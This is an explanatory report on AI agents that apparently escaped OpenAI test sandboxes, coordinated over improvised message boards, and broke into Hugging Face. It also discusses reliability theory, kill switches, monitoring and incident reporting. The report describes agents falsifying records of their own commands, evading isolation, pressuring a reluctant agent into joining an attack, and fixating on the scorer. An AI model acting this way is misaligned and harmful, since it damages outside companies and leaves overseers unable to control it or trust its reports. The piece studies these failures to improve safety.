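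Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs of this incident, and the company's technical report describes three. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to an ExploitGym test and its message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise how important the message board was, and agents set up a new one the next day.

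The break-in was therefore not a complete unknown unknown for OpenAI. Each warning reached somebody, but the people who restarted the tests did not have all the information.

The coordination and its scale were more surprising. OpenAI trains models to share work through an official tool, and it believes that an unplanned side effect was that they generalised this to improvised channels. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contained false entries, because agents had found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says that even she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

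Coordination can make a very unlikely attack likely. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.1%. If the agents share what they find, only one agent needs to make each discovery, and the group is almost certain to have all three. Developers who tested only single agents would have a very poor idea of what such a group can do.

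The agents were also poor checks on each other. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One agent paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some of them argued with the others.

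### OpenAI's response

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would perform in future incidents, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this one.

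OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested the security of its research systems.

On 20 September, an agent in a training sandbox got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. Detection had improved greatly, however. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report from Chinese state television, states that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff stepped in three minutes later. But the training job ran for another two and a half hours, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation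 of its most capable models until 1 October.

Some of the changes are specific to this kind of failure. OpenAI removed the software service from these sandboxes and blocked the route the agent used in September. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes broader changes: training offline and having the company's strongest models search for ways out. Those models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated agents to communicate. Such searches can find routes that no engineer has thought of, but somebody first has to decide what counts as an escape. Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle".

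Measures for stopping a system depend least on imagining failures in advance. Under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. For the most severe alarms, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Responders can apply the new rule without understanding what the agents are doing, because it requires a reason to continue. The rule still depends on an alarm, and the monitors look for listed signs such as deception, cheating and data theft, so they may miss harmful behaviour that shows none of them.

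OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. A limited trial between these stages can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial, in which a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company withdrew access, added safeguards and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though a replay can only test for behaviour people have already seen.

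OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. For the same reason, a review can miss problems that the reviewers don't think to ask about.

### Habits of high-reliability organisations

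In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to ask how some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They studied US air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits of such organisations in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999):

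- Preoccupation with failure: people believe that the system has failure modes they have not yet seen. They study near misses, and treat a long quiet period as a reason to look harder.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different training propose several explanations for an odd event before they settle on a familiar one.
- Sensitivity to operations: somebody always watches what the system is actually doing and asks whether known causes explain it.
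- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising, so that they can combine familiar actions in new ways.
- Deference to expertise: decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The first two habits might have made a difference at OpenAI. After the crash on 4 July, investigators treated the problem largely as a security hole and closed it. Someone reluctant to simplify would also have asked why agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages, and whether they would find another way to do it. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a company that runs tens of thousands of agents gets many odd signals. OpenAI has not published how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless.

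Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that AI teams need these habits because every AI system works within a human organisation and can magnify that organisation's mistakes. He concludes that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. He wants AI systems to help by looking for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour, in the human team and in their surroundings.

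The case for these habits is persuasive, but they are expensive and hard to keep up. If a technology is safe only in organisations that have them, most buyers should not use it for anything dangerous. The July incident also complicates the proposal that AI should monitor itself. Agents falsified some records of their own actions, so a monitor needs evidence that they cannot alter.

### Being poised to adapt

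David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, distinguishes robustness from resilience. A robust system copes with disturbances that its designers have modelled. Resilience, as Woods uses the word, is the capacity to adapt when a disturbance falls outside the model, and he calls a system with this capacity "poised to adapt". The capacity has to exist before the surprise, so an organisation must have more people, time and authority available than an ordinary day requires.

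A team that is already busy has little of this capacity. Suppose ten responders can each investigate four alarms a day, and they usually get 38 in total. On a day with 60 alarms, they would leave 20 unexamined, and a new kind of failure may be among them. If managers can call in five more people who already know the systems, the team can examine all 60. Waymo's remote staff had no such reserve when the power cut in San Francisco caused more requests than they could answer.

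AI companies have shown that they can adapt within weeks. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its agents had escaped sandboxes. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety. But in July, agents went from their first look at Hugging Face's internal data to running commands on its servers in less than 12 hours. To respond that quickly, a company needs trained people on duty who already have the authority to stop a test.

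### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better habits could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before people can step in.

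His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow thought extra safeguards could make matters worse by adding complexity. He also argued that complexity calls for local staff who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and that an organisation cannot fully have both. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carriers switch between the two, with crews following the chain of command in routine work but deferring to whoever has the relevant skill when the pace rises.

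Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Defenders of the other theory can answer that no US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident.

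Three Mile Island gives Perrow less support than he claimed. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that this could uncover the core, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. An organisation that passed on reports of near misses might have prevented the accident.

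Air traffic control supports both sides, because it shows that careful organisations can keep accidents very rare but can also stop noticing a danger. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 85 near misses in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

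Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow gave no rate at which normal accidents should occur, so a long safe period does not refute him. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, and without a comparison group they could not show that the habits caused those records. Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that air traffic controllers deliberately keep aircraft far apart, which loosens the coupling. Air traffic control's safety record is then partly a result of design, and does not show that good habits can overcome tight coupling.

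The break-in at Hugging Face fits parts of both accounts. A software installation service connected agents that OpenAI believed were isolated, the kind of hidden interaction that Perrow described. But the first warning came more than six weeks before the attack, so there was time to act on it. The most useful response is probably to loosen the coupling, with offline training and fast shutdowns, and also to make sure that odd observations reach people who can act on them.

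### Reporting incidents and near misses

Aviation has had a system for passing on such observations since 1976, but AI has no equivalent on this scale. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. They usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly.

Since January 2026, a California law has required frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, so many near misses do not qualify. The fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Regulators can learn about disasters through these laws, but developers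 learn most about unseen failures from events that caused little or no harm.

The public still learns about those events mainly from what companies choose to disclose. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models, which had reached the internet because an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had escaped. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 runs, but OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone.

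METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. The July investigation was a step in this direction, but OpenAI set the terms. The investigators had six days on site, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important removal. They also admit that, while writing the report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The NTSB, by contrast, did not need Uber's permission to investigate the Tempe crash.

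Outside researchers have since gained more regular access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would work on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest, but it is voluntary and covers only one company.
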